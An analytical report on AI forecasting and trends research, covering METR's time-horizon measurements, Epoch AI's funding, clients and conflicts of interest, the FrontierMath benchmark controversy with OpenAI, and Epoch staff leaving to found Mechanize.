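The seven-month line was too low each time, by a growing factor. It implied a 12-hour horizon in about May 2027, and Opus 4.6 reached that 15 months earlier. The four-month line did much better, but its last prediction was still only half the measured figure. METR's estimates are very uncertain. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes the predictions from both lines. METR also changed its set of tasks before it measured Opus 4.6.

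The result of "extending the line" therefore depends on which years the forecaster chooses to fit. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that the horizon's doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), Greenblatt also recalled finding some arguments for much faster progress reasonably compelling. Those arguments implied that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it had barely passed two.

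The expert panel seems to have used the slower trend. In April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours gives 3.4 hours, and doubling every four months gives 6.4. Less than three weeks into the survey, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Extending the trend from the latest year of METR's data would probably have given a more accurate forecast than the panel's.

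### How good the ruler is

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculated both after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error could still distort the doubling time if METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which the post lacked the data to check. METR (2026) estimated in March that noise in task lengths may justify cutting the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

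The trend data is weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the lengths of the others. In May, when it added the Mythos model, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The best models had reached the limit of what the task set could reliably measure about 14 months after METR first published the trend.

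Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. With steady progress, horizons should have risen quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and more slowly afterwards. The best models had left that range by early 2025, and their horizons then began doubling faster, which makes a real acceleration more plausible.

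### A one-year test with 421 forecasters

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began one of the yearly surveys that Eli Lifland helps to run. Most of its 421 respondents had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that this would go extremely badly above 10%. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

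| Quantity | Known at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
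| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These respondents did far better on benchmarks than the 2022 tournament's participants, but they were forecasting over a much shorter period and had seen two more years of fast progress. Their median forecasts were more accurate than the no-change rule on all five benchmarks, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents argued that its tasks were hard but didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

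Their revenue forecast shows where extending a trend line doesn't help. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold in the year, so even tripling the correct figure, to $19.2 billion, would have been too low.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of correct benchmark forecasts could not show which group was right about 2030. Some people with long timelines also expect quick gains on benchmarks, but think those gains are weaker evidence of how close human-level machines are.

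### Epoch's index and other projections

Epoch's index of model capabilities combines many benchmarks, so it is less sensitive than METR's chart to the quirks of one set of tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, five points above the previous best, set by GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year. Differences of this size are hard to interpret. Using a revised method with better-justified error ranges, Bogaart and colleagues gave Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

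The index began to climb faster in late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, so anyone who had extended its earlier straight-line trend would have forecast too little progress.

By contrast, growth in the AI computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. Someone who extended the 2023 rate for two years would have predicted 36-fold growth, but the actual growth was about sixfold. An error that large would seriously distort any timeline based on chip supply.

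Continued measurement is useful mainly because it detects such changes of pace. Anyone can extend an existing chart, and experts have struggled to forecast better than that, but last year's slope may be wrong, so someone has to keep the chart up to date. Updating the estimated doubling time from seven months to four cut the error on Opus 4.6 from more than fourfold to twofold. A single new data point can't show whether the trend has changed, so one high score from Fable 5.2 is weak evidence that it has sped up.

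Epoch's more ambitious projections are mostly untested. Its 2025 report on what AI might look like in 2030 extrapolates trends in computing power and benchmarks, so it can't be fully checked for years. Its forecast of how many models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 can be checked soon, though the count will be partly an estimate.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, which Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It uses METR's trend but assumes that each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the line bends upwards even on a logarithmic chart. Because the scenario gives dates and numbers, readers could check it early.

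The first checks found slower progress than the scenario predicted. In August 2025, commenters under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, while the best model had reached about 75%. The best score at the end of the year was still 80.9%. Another commenter noted that the scenario's curve put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes, and even the Mythos model fell short of four hours in May 2026. The bent curve therefore overestimated the 80% horizon, while the straight seven-month line underestimated the 50% horizon.

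In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues came to a very different view (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). METR's assessment of Anthropic, published that month, estimated that progress there was running at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. That makes the AI-driven part about 2^0.8, or 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of their scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given a 50% chance that AI would outclass the best human AI researchers before 2029. Everyone in the group now thinks this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development.

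This comparison covers only one quantity in the scenario, at one company. At the low end of METR's range, the same arithmetic gives an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.2. The authors also have an obvious interest in the scenario's success, although they lengthened their own timelines during 2025 when the evidence went against it.

The technology writer Ramez Naam reached the opposite conclusion in the same month. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own staff's work. Converting Epoch's index scores into METR's units gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts those at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October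 than the charts implied.

METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which is well beyond the range in which it trusts its own measurements. Naam's critics also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the real tasks may be impossible. Even with a large allowance for these points, a wide gap would remain. METR expects a gap because its tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, while real work depends on context and other people. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the quality of the whole result.

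Naam and *AI 2027* could both be right about the present, because a researcher who checks the output can work much faster even with a model that is reliable only on short tasks. They disagree about whether the remaining human work will soon hold progress back.

### What the results mean for decisions

Benchmark trends are a poor guide to how well models do open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that score highest on Epoch's index. METR has run into the same problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of them useful, according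 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Evidence on how well forecasters predict AI's dangers is limited and mixed. The 421 forecasters gave a median 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did. Many had doubted that models could give much practical help to people with only basic training. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk. Decision-makers therefore can't yet use accuracy in forecasting benchmarks to decide whose views on catastrophe to trust.

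Measurements don't settle timelines either, because people with the same data forecast very different dates. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will outclass the best AI researchers more than 20 years before the panel's median date for AGI. The two milestones are defined differently, but the larger disagreement is over how much would follow once AI outclassed the best researchers. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey because researchers disagreed so much about what AI test results would imply. The survey asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict AI's effects on society given various hypothetical results.

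For a funder choosing between short and long timelines, how time horizons relate to AGI therefore matters more than the tested part of a forecast, the estimate of next year's time horizon. Even a good estimate changes the choice only if the funder also has a view on that relationship, and nobody has a track record of predicting it.

Trend data is more useful when a decision depends on the measured quantity itself. For example, Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reported that Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part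 in its assessment, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

METR's central estimate of twice the earlier rate is at the threshold, and its range of 1.3 to 3 times extends to both sides of it. A more precise estimate of the slope could change what Anthropic has to do, which is rarely true of trend data. But outsiders can't check the estimate against the evidence Anthropic redacted.

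## Whether the work mainly serves investors

Investors as well as regulators care about the speed of AI progress, because it affects what AI companies and chipmakers are worth. Critics of trends research suspect that it mainly benefits investors and that its charts feed hype. Their suspicion combines three claims: that investors use the data, that the data leads them to put more money into AI, and that researchers shape their work to please them. An organisation that depends on investors' money has a reason to please them, and Epoch publishes enough about its finances to test that part of the third claim.

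### Epoch's donors and clients

The main public record is Epoch AI's *Funders*, which covers every donor who has given $70,000 or more:

| Donor | Gifts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1.96m (June 2022), $0.19m (February 2023), $6.92m (April 2023), $4.13m (April 2024), $0.07m (March 2025), $8.5m (April 2025), $2.74m (March 2026), $0.6m (July 2026), $22.73m (October 2026) | $47.85m |
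| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $195,000 (May 2026), $451,000 (October 2026) | $646,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | January 2025 | $600,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | January 2025 | $400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | January 2025 | $200,000 |
| Sentinel Bio | $80,000 (September 2024), $85,000 (September 2025) | $165,000 |
| Carl Shulman | March 2023 | $100,000 |
| Girish Sastry | December 2025 | $100,000 |
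| Schmidt Sciences | December 2025 | Not published |

The published amounts add up to about $50.1 million, of which Coefficient gave 96%. Coefficient's October grant alone is more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025. Most of Coefficient's money is general support, which Epoch can spend as it chooses. If any single organisation could influence Epoch's work through funding, it would be Coefficient, a charitable funder that worries about AI risk. Epoch is still not completely separate from investors' interests, because some large donors to AI safety hold much of their wealth in AI companies.

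Epoch's paid clients are more varied:

| Type | Client and work |
|---|---|
| Investment firms | Bridgewater Associates' AIA Labs (consultations, 2025–26); Sequoia Capital Global Equities (research on trends in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, 2025) |
| AI companies | OpenAI (a mathematics benchmark and related work, 2024–26); Google DeepMind (a joint report and model tests, 2024–26); xAI (model tests, 2025); Blitzy (coding tests, 2025); Anthropic (a small benchmark pilot, 2024) |
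| Public bodies | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (consultations, 2024–25); the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (analysis of chip generations, 2025); EU AI Office (technical consultations, 2026) |
| Nonprofits and universities | METR (a software benchmark, 2025); Stanford's AI Index (reports on AI costs and applications, 2024–25); the Electric Power Research Institute (a report on power demand, 2024–25) |

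Epoch does not publish what these clients paid, but its totals for 2025 allow a rough estimate. It raised $10.3 million that year from "donors and collaborators", as Epoch AI reported in January 2026. The gifts it lists for 2025 come to $9,955,000, which leaves

$10,300,000 − $9,955,000 = $345,000

or about 3% of the total. That remainder has to cover Schmidt Sciences' gift, every donation under $70,000 and the fees for 13 commissions. Even if all of it were fees, the average commission would have brought in less than $27,000. This looks too low. Epoch says it may leave jobs under $30,000 off its list, and the list still has 12 entries that date wholly or partly from 2025. Some clients probably paid in other years, or Epoch may not count all its fees as money raised.

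If the 13 commissions instead averaged $100,000, they would have brought in $1.3 million, about 12% of the year's income. If investment firms paid for two of them, those firms would have provided around 2% of the income. Fees could still cover a larger share of running costs, because the April 2025 grant was probably meant to last more than a year. The $1.3 million would be about a quarter of the $5 million Epoch spent in 2025. Under any plausible assumption, investors pay for a small part of Epoch's work.

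Epoch's American tax filing for 2024 covers only part of its finances, because until early 2025 Epoch operated through a fiscal sponsor, another nonprofit that handled its money. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, a copy of the filing on a website about nonprofits, lists $100,000 in fees for services and $80,010 in gifts, so paid work made up 56% of the revenue it reports. That share doesn't reflect Epoch's funding as a whole, because the filing leaves out Coefficient's $4.1 million grant of April 2024 and includes only $84,231 of spending.

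Donors can also pay for work that mostly benefits somebody else. Coefficient gave Epoch $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, which hedge funds can use for free. Although Epoch tries not to subsidise its clients, its donors still subsidise investors who use its free data.

Epoch is also open about investors being part of its audience. In Epoch AI's 2025 statement of its aims, Sevilla argued that a few insiders hold most information about AI, and that outsiders need up-to-date data for decisions "in investments, governance and elsewhere". Some of what Epoch sells suits investors particularly well. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers a retainer service that includes answers to clients' questions within 24 hours and "AI market forecasts". Epoch also sells one-hour calls with a senior analyst for purposes such as "technical due diligence" on claims about a model's training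 compute, which an investor would want before buying into an AI company.

### Investors' use of the charts

Those two paying firms are good evidence that some investors find the analysis useful. Investors also use the free data, and the most prominent example comes from BOND, a venture capital firm. Meeker, Simons and colleagues (2025), in *Trends*, a presentation of 340 slides, took five charts in a row from Epoch near the beginning:

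| Quantity | Growth on BOND's slide | Same growth as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to train AI models | 260% a year | 3.6× |
| Training compute | 360% a year | 4.6× |
| Gains from better algorithms | 200% a year | 3× |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 150% a year | 2.5× |
| Number of new large-scale models | 167% a year | 2.7× |

The slides join the five trends with the words "Led To", as if each had caused the next. Epoch's data does not establish this, and it is hard to see why more training compute would by itself produce better algorithms. The next slides cover ChatGPT's users and revenue, so the presentation uses Epoch's measurements of what goes into AI to open an argument about its commercial growth. It also discusses competition, costs and losses, but Meeker and colleagues write as investors and make "a long-term case for optimism".

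Reports that use Epoch's estimates can also leave out the uncertainty. A report on the chipmaker Cerebras by Contrary Research, which is part of a venture firm, used Epoch's data to show how fast demand for computing had grown. It gave GPT-4's training compute as 21 billion petaFLOP, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without qualification, though Epoch labels that estimate "Speculative". The growth trend would hold even if the estimate for one model were far off, but a reader of the Cerebras report would not know how uncertain the GPT-4 figure was.

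Companies also use the charts in presentations. A grantmaker on Manifund, a website where selected people distribute donors' money, recalled seeing Epoch's graphs in a slide deck by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and cited this as a promising sign of Epoch's reach. In a keynote at a Microsoft conference, Nadella also said that AI's performance was doubling "every six months or so", according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite*. That is fourfold growth a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 4.17-fold annual growth in training compute. Computer Weekly named no source for the figure, and Nadella could easily have taken it from somewhere else. If it did come from compute data, he was describing growth in what companies put into AI as growth in what AI can do.

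Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went furthest in turning AI trends into money. His essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, drew on Epoch's estimates of training compute and extended two trends, growth in compute and more efficient algorithms. He estimated that each multiplies "effective compute" by a little over three every year, so together they multiply it by about ten. From this, and from expected improvements in how people use the models, he argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible.

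The same year, he started an investment fund named after the essay. By September 2025 it managed more than $2 billion, according to Finviz's *This $2 Billion Hedge Fund Led by a Former OpenAI Researcher*. He also gave Epoch $200,000 in January 2025 to pilot a new benchmark. The gift is only 0.4% of the published total, so it gave him little power over the institute, but it shows that a professional AI investor thought more measurement was worth funding.

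### Whether the data raises investment

Aschenbrenner's fund is the best candidate for a case in which trend lines attracted capital, but investors may have backed him because he had worked inside OpenAI or because he had a large following. Finviz reported that the fund had also taken out a very large hedge against the whole semiconductor industry, so it was not simply buying everything that would gain from more computing.

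Buying listed shares also doesn't pay directly for data centres. When a fund buys a chipmaker's shares on the stock market, the money goes to the previous owner. The company benefits only indirectly, if a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. A venture firm that buys new shares in a start-up finances it directly, so charts in a venture firm's presentation could matter more than charts read by a fund that trades listed shares.

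Large investors have less need of free charts because they can produce their own analysis. Goldman Sachs estimated that the AI build-out would cost about $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031, using its own analysts' projections for Nvidia and assuming that Nvidia receives 75% of spending on compute. Investors can also buy research on individual companies. In *Anthropic*, an analyst note for the financial data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) calculated that a gross margin of 40 to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 would justify Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion. Rolfes estimated that the company would be worth 70 to 81% less if its margin were below 35%. Investors can find that margin from Anthropic's accounts, but not from the growth in training compute.

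Commercial analysts sometimes publish the same quantities as Epoch. In June 2026 Rolfes put annualised revenue, meaning the current rate of sales extended over a year, at about $47 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion to $33 billion for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reported in August that the two companies' combined figure had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year. This growth was encouraging for investors, but those who paid for PitchBook's research already had most of this information.

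The Manifund grantmaker considered whether Epoch's data draws more people into the race to build AI by showing them how important it is, and guessed that the effect is small because the belief that AI is important is already widespread. This argument is reasonable for investors in 2026, when AI companies are among the most valuable in the world, but less convincing for 2022, when Epoch published its paper on compute growth and far fewer investors were paying attention.

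The sums are so large that trend data could increase investment by an amount that matters but is too small to detect in the investment figures. If it raised Goldman's $7.6 trillion by just 0.01%, the increase would be $760 million, about 150 times Epoch's spending in 2025. This calculation is not evidence that trend data has any influence, because even a tiny assumed influence would produce a large sum. There is good evidence that investors use the charts, but the only evidence that the charts increase investment is one ambiguous fund and a plausible mechanism.

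### Safeguards and stock holdings

Epoch's funding page addresses the concern that funders shape its work. Epoch wants full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and prefers projects with public results and partners who make important decisions about AI, especially governments. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit into its mission, mainly its public research. It publishes the names of its funders and clients, and has promised to disclose all industry sponsorship of its research. It adopted part of this policy after not telling all contributors to its mathematics benchmark that OpenAI was funding it.

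These rules protect the published work better than the private work. Epoch AI's *Consultation General Terms and Conditions* let clients use the advice only inside their own businesses and forbid them to mention Epoch publicly without its consent. Outsiders therefore can't compare what Epoch tells a hedge fund with what it tells the public. Epoch advertises the retainer as a guide for "business decision-making", but it also states in the terms that its advice is not investment advice and that clients have no right to rely on it for financial decisions. This disclaimer is probably ordinary legal caution.

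A policy of editorial independence also does not determine which questions Epoch takes up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* presents the institute's data on companies' revenue, funding and valuations as a service to researchers, policymakers and the public. Revenue helps show how widely people use AI and how much companies can spend on the next model, but valuations matter mostly to investors. The choice of topics alone does not show whether Epoch collected the valuations for investors.

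Epoch's own investments create a more direct conflict of interest. It invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio, and says any gains would increase its capacity "in scenarios when our work matters most". This reasoning is sound, since AI stocks will probably rise if AI advances quickly, giving Epoch more money when people most need to understand AI. But the investments also give it a stake in the success of companies it measures, and it does not publish how much it holds or in which companies.

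Epoch's stake in AI stocks is probably too small to distort its broad trend charts. Suppose it held $3 million in these stocks and an overoptimistic report somehow raised their prices by 1%. Epoch would gain $30,000, about 0.1% of Coefficient's October grant, and would risk the reputation that attracts such grants.

Findings about single companies are more of a concern, because a report on one chipmaker's sales could move its share price. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm that covers the same industry, has stricter rules. According to its *Compliance Policies*, it monitors employees' personal accounts and restricts trading in hundreds of AI and semiconductor securities, and in any others that feature prominently in its recent or planned articles. Epoch's clients promise not to give it confidential information that could move share prices, and its terms let Epoch and its staff rely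 on that promise when they invest. The promise does not cover what staff know about Epoch's own upcoming publications. Epoch may have an internal rule against trading on such knowledge, but neither its terms nor its funding page includes one.

### Findings that could discourage investors

Epoch published the test in which leading models fell short of its own staff's standard, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both been its clients. It would have had little reason to do so if it were trying to please investors or AI companies. Accurate data like this can reduce hype by distinguishing high test scores from useful work.

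Its trend data has included some discouraging news as well. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* compared OpenAI's plans with its past growth. OpenAI expected its data-centre capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Epoch took 12 gigawatts as an example:

√(12 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 2.5× a year

That would be slower than the threefold annual growth of 2023 to 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also seemed to be expanding their computing power faster than the industry as a whole, which no company can do indefinitely because it would eventually need every chip in the world. Both points should worry an investor who values a chipmaker on the assumption that its largest customers will keep tripling their capacity.

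The article was a mild test of how investors respond to bad news. Epoch called the slower rate "still very fast" and noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Spending has kept rising since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. No investor is known to have cut back because of the May article.

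Presenters choose which charts to show, so Epoch's work could encourage optimism even if Epoch published good and bad news equally. BOND's five slides all show rapid growth. A venture firm making a case for optimism has less reason to show Epoch's finding that growth in chip supply has slowed since 2023.

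## Whether the work speeds up AI development

Trends research could speed up AI development in ways other than attracting extra investment. Researchers might produce something, such as a good test, that helps developers build better models. Staff might leave and use what they had learned to build AI themselves. More companies and governments might decide to compete after seeing clear data on who is ahead.

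Epoch AI acknowledged in 2025 that many of its projects might advance the state of the art. Its examples were its mathematics benchmark, its studies of what limits further scaling, and its research on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size and training data to its performance. Sevilla has also said that a paper on distributed training plausibly speeds up AI, and that Epoch accepts this downside for the sake of better public evidence.

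### A test that OpenAI paid for

The FrontierMath benchmark is a set of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model with a score of about 25%, and the same day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January a contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many people who had worked on the problems didn't know about the funding. Fortune (2025) and other outlets covered the story.

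Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing as a check. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI therefore had a difficult test that its competitors could not run themselves.

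According to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, Epoch paid mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. It asked them to keep the problems secret and not to email them or put them in online editors, so many assumed that no AI company would see them. Epoch's contract with OpenAI barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, which came only just before the o3 launch. But Epoch could have told all contributors that an AI company was paying, and it told only some of them.

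Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder and treated openness with contributors as non-negotiable. One of the mathematicians wrote that it had been obvious from the start that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the most likely one. This mathematician had thought the project a worse trade-off for safety than their own research. They drafted an email withdrawing from it but never sent it, and were later glad they had stayed.

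Epoch has promised to disclose its sponsors and said it will tell contributors in advance who can see the data. For future benchmarks, it also intends to keep ownership and give AI companies equal access. These rules don't undo the original deal, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. In 2026, OpenAI also commissioned two more pieces of FrontierMath work, an audit of the data and a verifier for a set of unsolved problems.

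### Whether the test improved any model

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Commenters wanted the promise in writing, although one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it.

A model that had memorised solutions would do better on the problems OpenAI could see than on the ones Epoch had held back. Epoch had not finished the held-out set when OpenAI announced o3's score. Its lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not yet vouch for it. Epoch has since compared the results of three later OpenAI models on the two sets of problems, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark.

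| Model | Part of the benchmark | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, the models did worse on the problems OpenAI had than on the held-out ones, the opposite of what memorising would produce. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did somewhat better on the problems OpenAI had, but Epoch found that neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference was statistically significant. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide a small advantage from having seen the others. Still, the results are good evidence against wholesale memorising.

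They don't show whether OpenAI used FrontierMath in the way that worried critics most, which was to guide development without training on the problems. Researchers try many small changes to a model and keep the ones that raise its score, so they need a test that the model has not already mastered. If OpenAI could run FrontierMath whenever it liked, it could compare small experimental models and partly trained versions of large ones, while a rival got one score from Epoch after each release. An improvement found this way would raise scores on seen and unseen problems alike, so the gap between the columns would stay the same.

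*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* suggested that the written solutions could also help OpenAI check a model that grades each step of another model's reasoning. The post did not claim that OpenAI had done this.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. He said it had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. This is believable because Epoch began collecting problems only a few months before the launch. His statement does not cover the models OpenAI has built in the two years since, and outsiders see little of how the company runs the test. When Epoch tested o3-mini, its result differed from OpenAI's. According to a comment quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch could only suggest possible reasons, such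 as better internal tools or more computing per problem.

No public evidence shows that FrontierMath improved any model. Even if it did, OpenAI could probably have bought something similar elsewhere. One commenter asked how much longer it would have taken the company to hire mathematicians itself, and the post's author conceded that it would not have taken much longer. Another commenter estimated that about 1,000 problems would cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which OpenAI could easily afford, and it ordered only 300.

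A rough formula shows what the size of the effect depends on:

time saved = time OpenAI would have needed to build a substitute × share of its research that the test guides × speed-up in that share

If a substitute would have taken six months and the benchmark made 5% of the research 10% faster, it brought OpenAI's progress forward by 6 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.03 months, or about a day. With 12 months, 20% and 20%, the gain is about two weeks. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of the research the benchmark sped up, or by how much. The benchmark was also flawed for its first year and a half. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, after finding errors in 42% of the total.

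A commenter on the contractor's post guessed that the benefit of informing the world through FrontierMath outweighed the acceleration. The commenter's reasons included that how abruptly AI improves matters more than when it does, and that it was unclear whether FrontierMath affected the abruptness. Another commenter replied that the information would do little good if Epoch's leaders avoided talking about the risks in public.

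### Staff who left to build AI

In 2025 Besiroglu and three other Epoch employees left to start Mechanize, which builds simulated offices where AI agents practise job tasks and software scores their work. AI developers use such environments for reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reported that the company's goal is to automate all work, starting with software development. Mechanize wrote in a job advert, *Junior Software Engineer*, that its engineers create environments "to sell to the leading AI labs".

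The departures angered people who had seen Epoch as part of the AI safety movement. Fortune quoted Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, calling Besiroglu a traitor. According to Arab Times, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, took the news as near confirmation that Epoch's research "was directly feeding into frontier capability work".

Critics mainly complained that donors who wanted to make AI safer had paid for the groundwork of a company that aims to speed up AI development. Epoch had raised money and recruited staff on the Effective Altruism Forum, so some donors could reasonably have assumed that it shared their concerns. One commenter noted that in early 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025, and asked whether it should have offered to return what was left if its views changed in the meantime.

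Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, rejected the accusation. He wrote that he had never taken money meant for slowing AI down and that, as far as he knew, the grant that paid him had no such condition. He also wrote that none of the philanthropic donations went into the company. Mechanize did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. He thought it absurd that a former employee should have to follow the wishes of a past employer's donors forever.

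His critics replied that "meaningful" was vague. One also argued that his knowledge of AI trends had probably helped him see that the business could make money, so he would have benefited from Epoch's work even if he took no files. But knowledge of this kind is hard to restrict, and much of it was already on Epoch's website.

Chris Leong, another critic, was more worried about trust. A forecasting organisation needs staff who disagree with one another and outsiders who will talk to it freely. Both become harder to get if people fear that someone there will use what they learn to start an AI company. Some professions have rules about this, and governments often restrict what officials may do for a time after they leave.

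An Epoch employee replied that hiring only committed safety advocates would create an intellectual bubble. Another participant pointed out that former OpenAI employees use what they learned there to warn the public, which OpenAI presumably dislikes, and few people in AI safety want to stop them. A general rule against using knowledge in ways a former employer opposes would therefore silence whistleblowers too. A narrower rule might avoid this, such as a waiting period before a benchmark's designer can sell training data for the abilities the benchmark measures.

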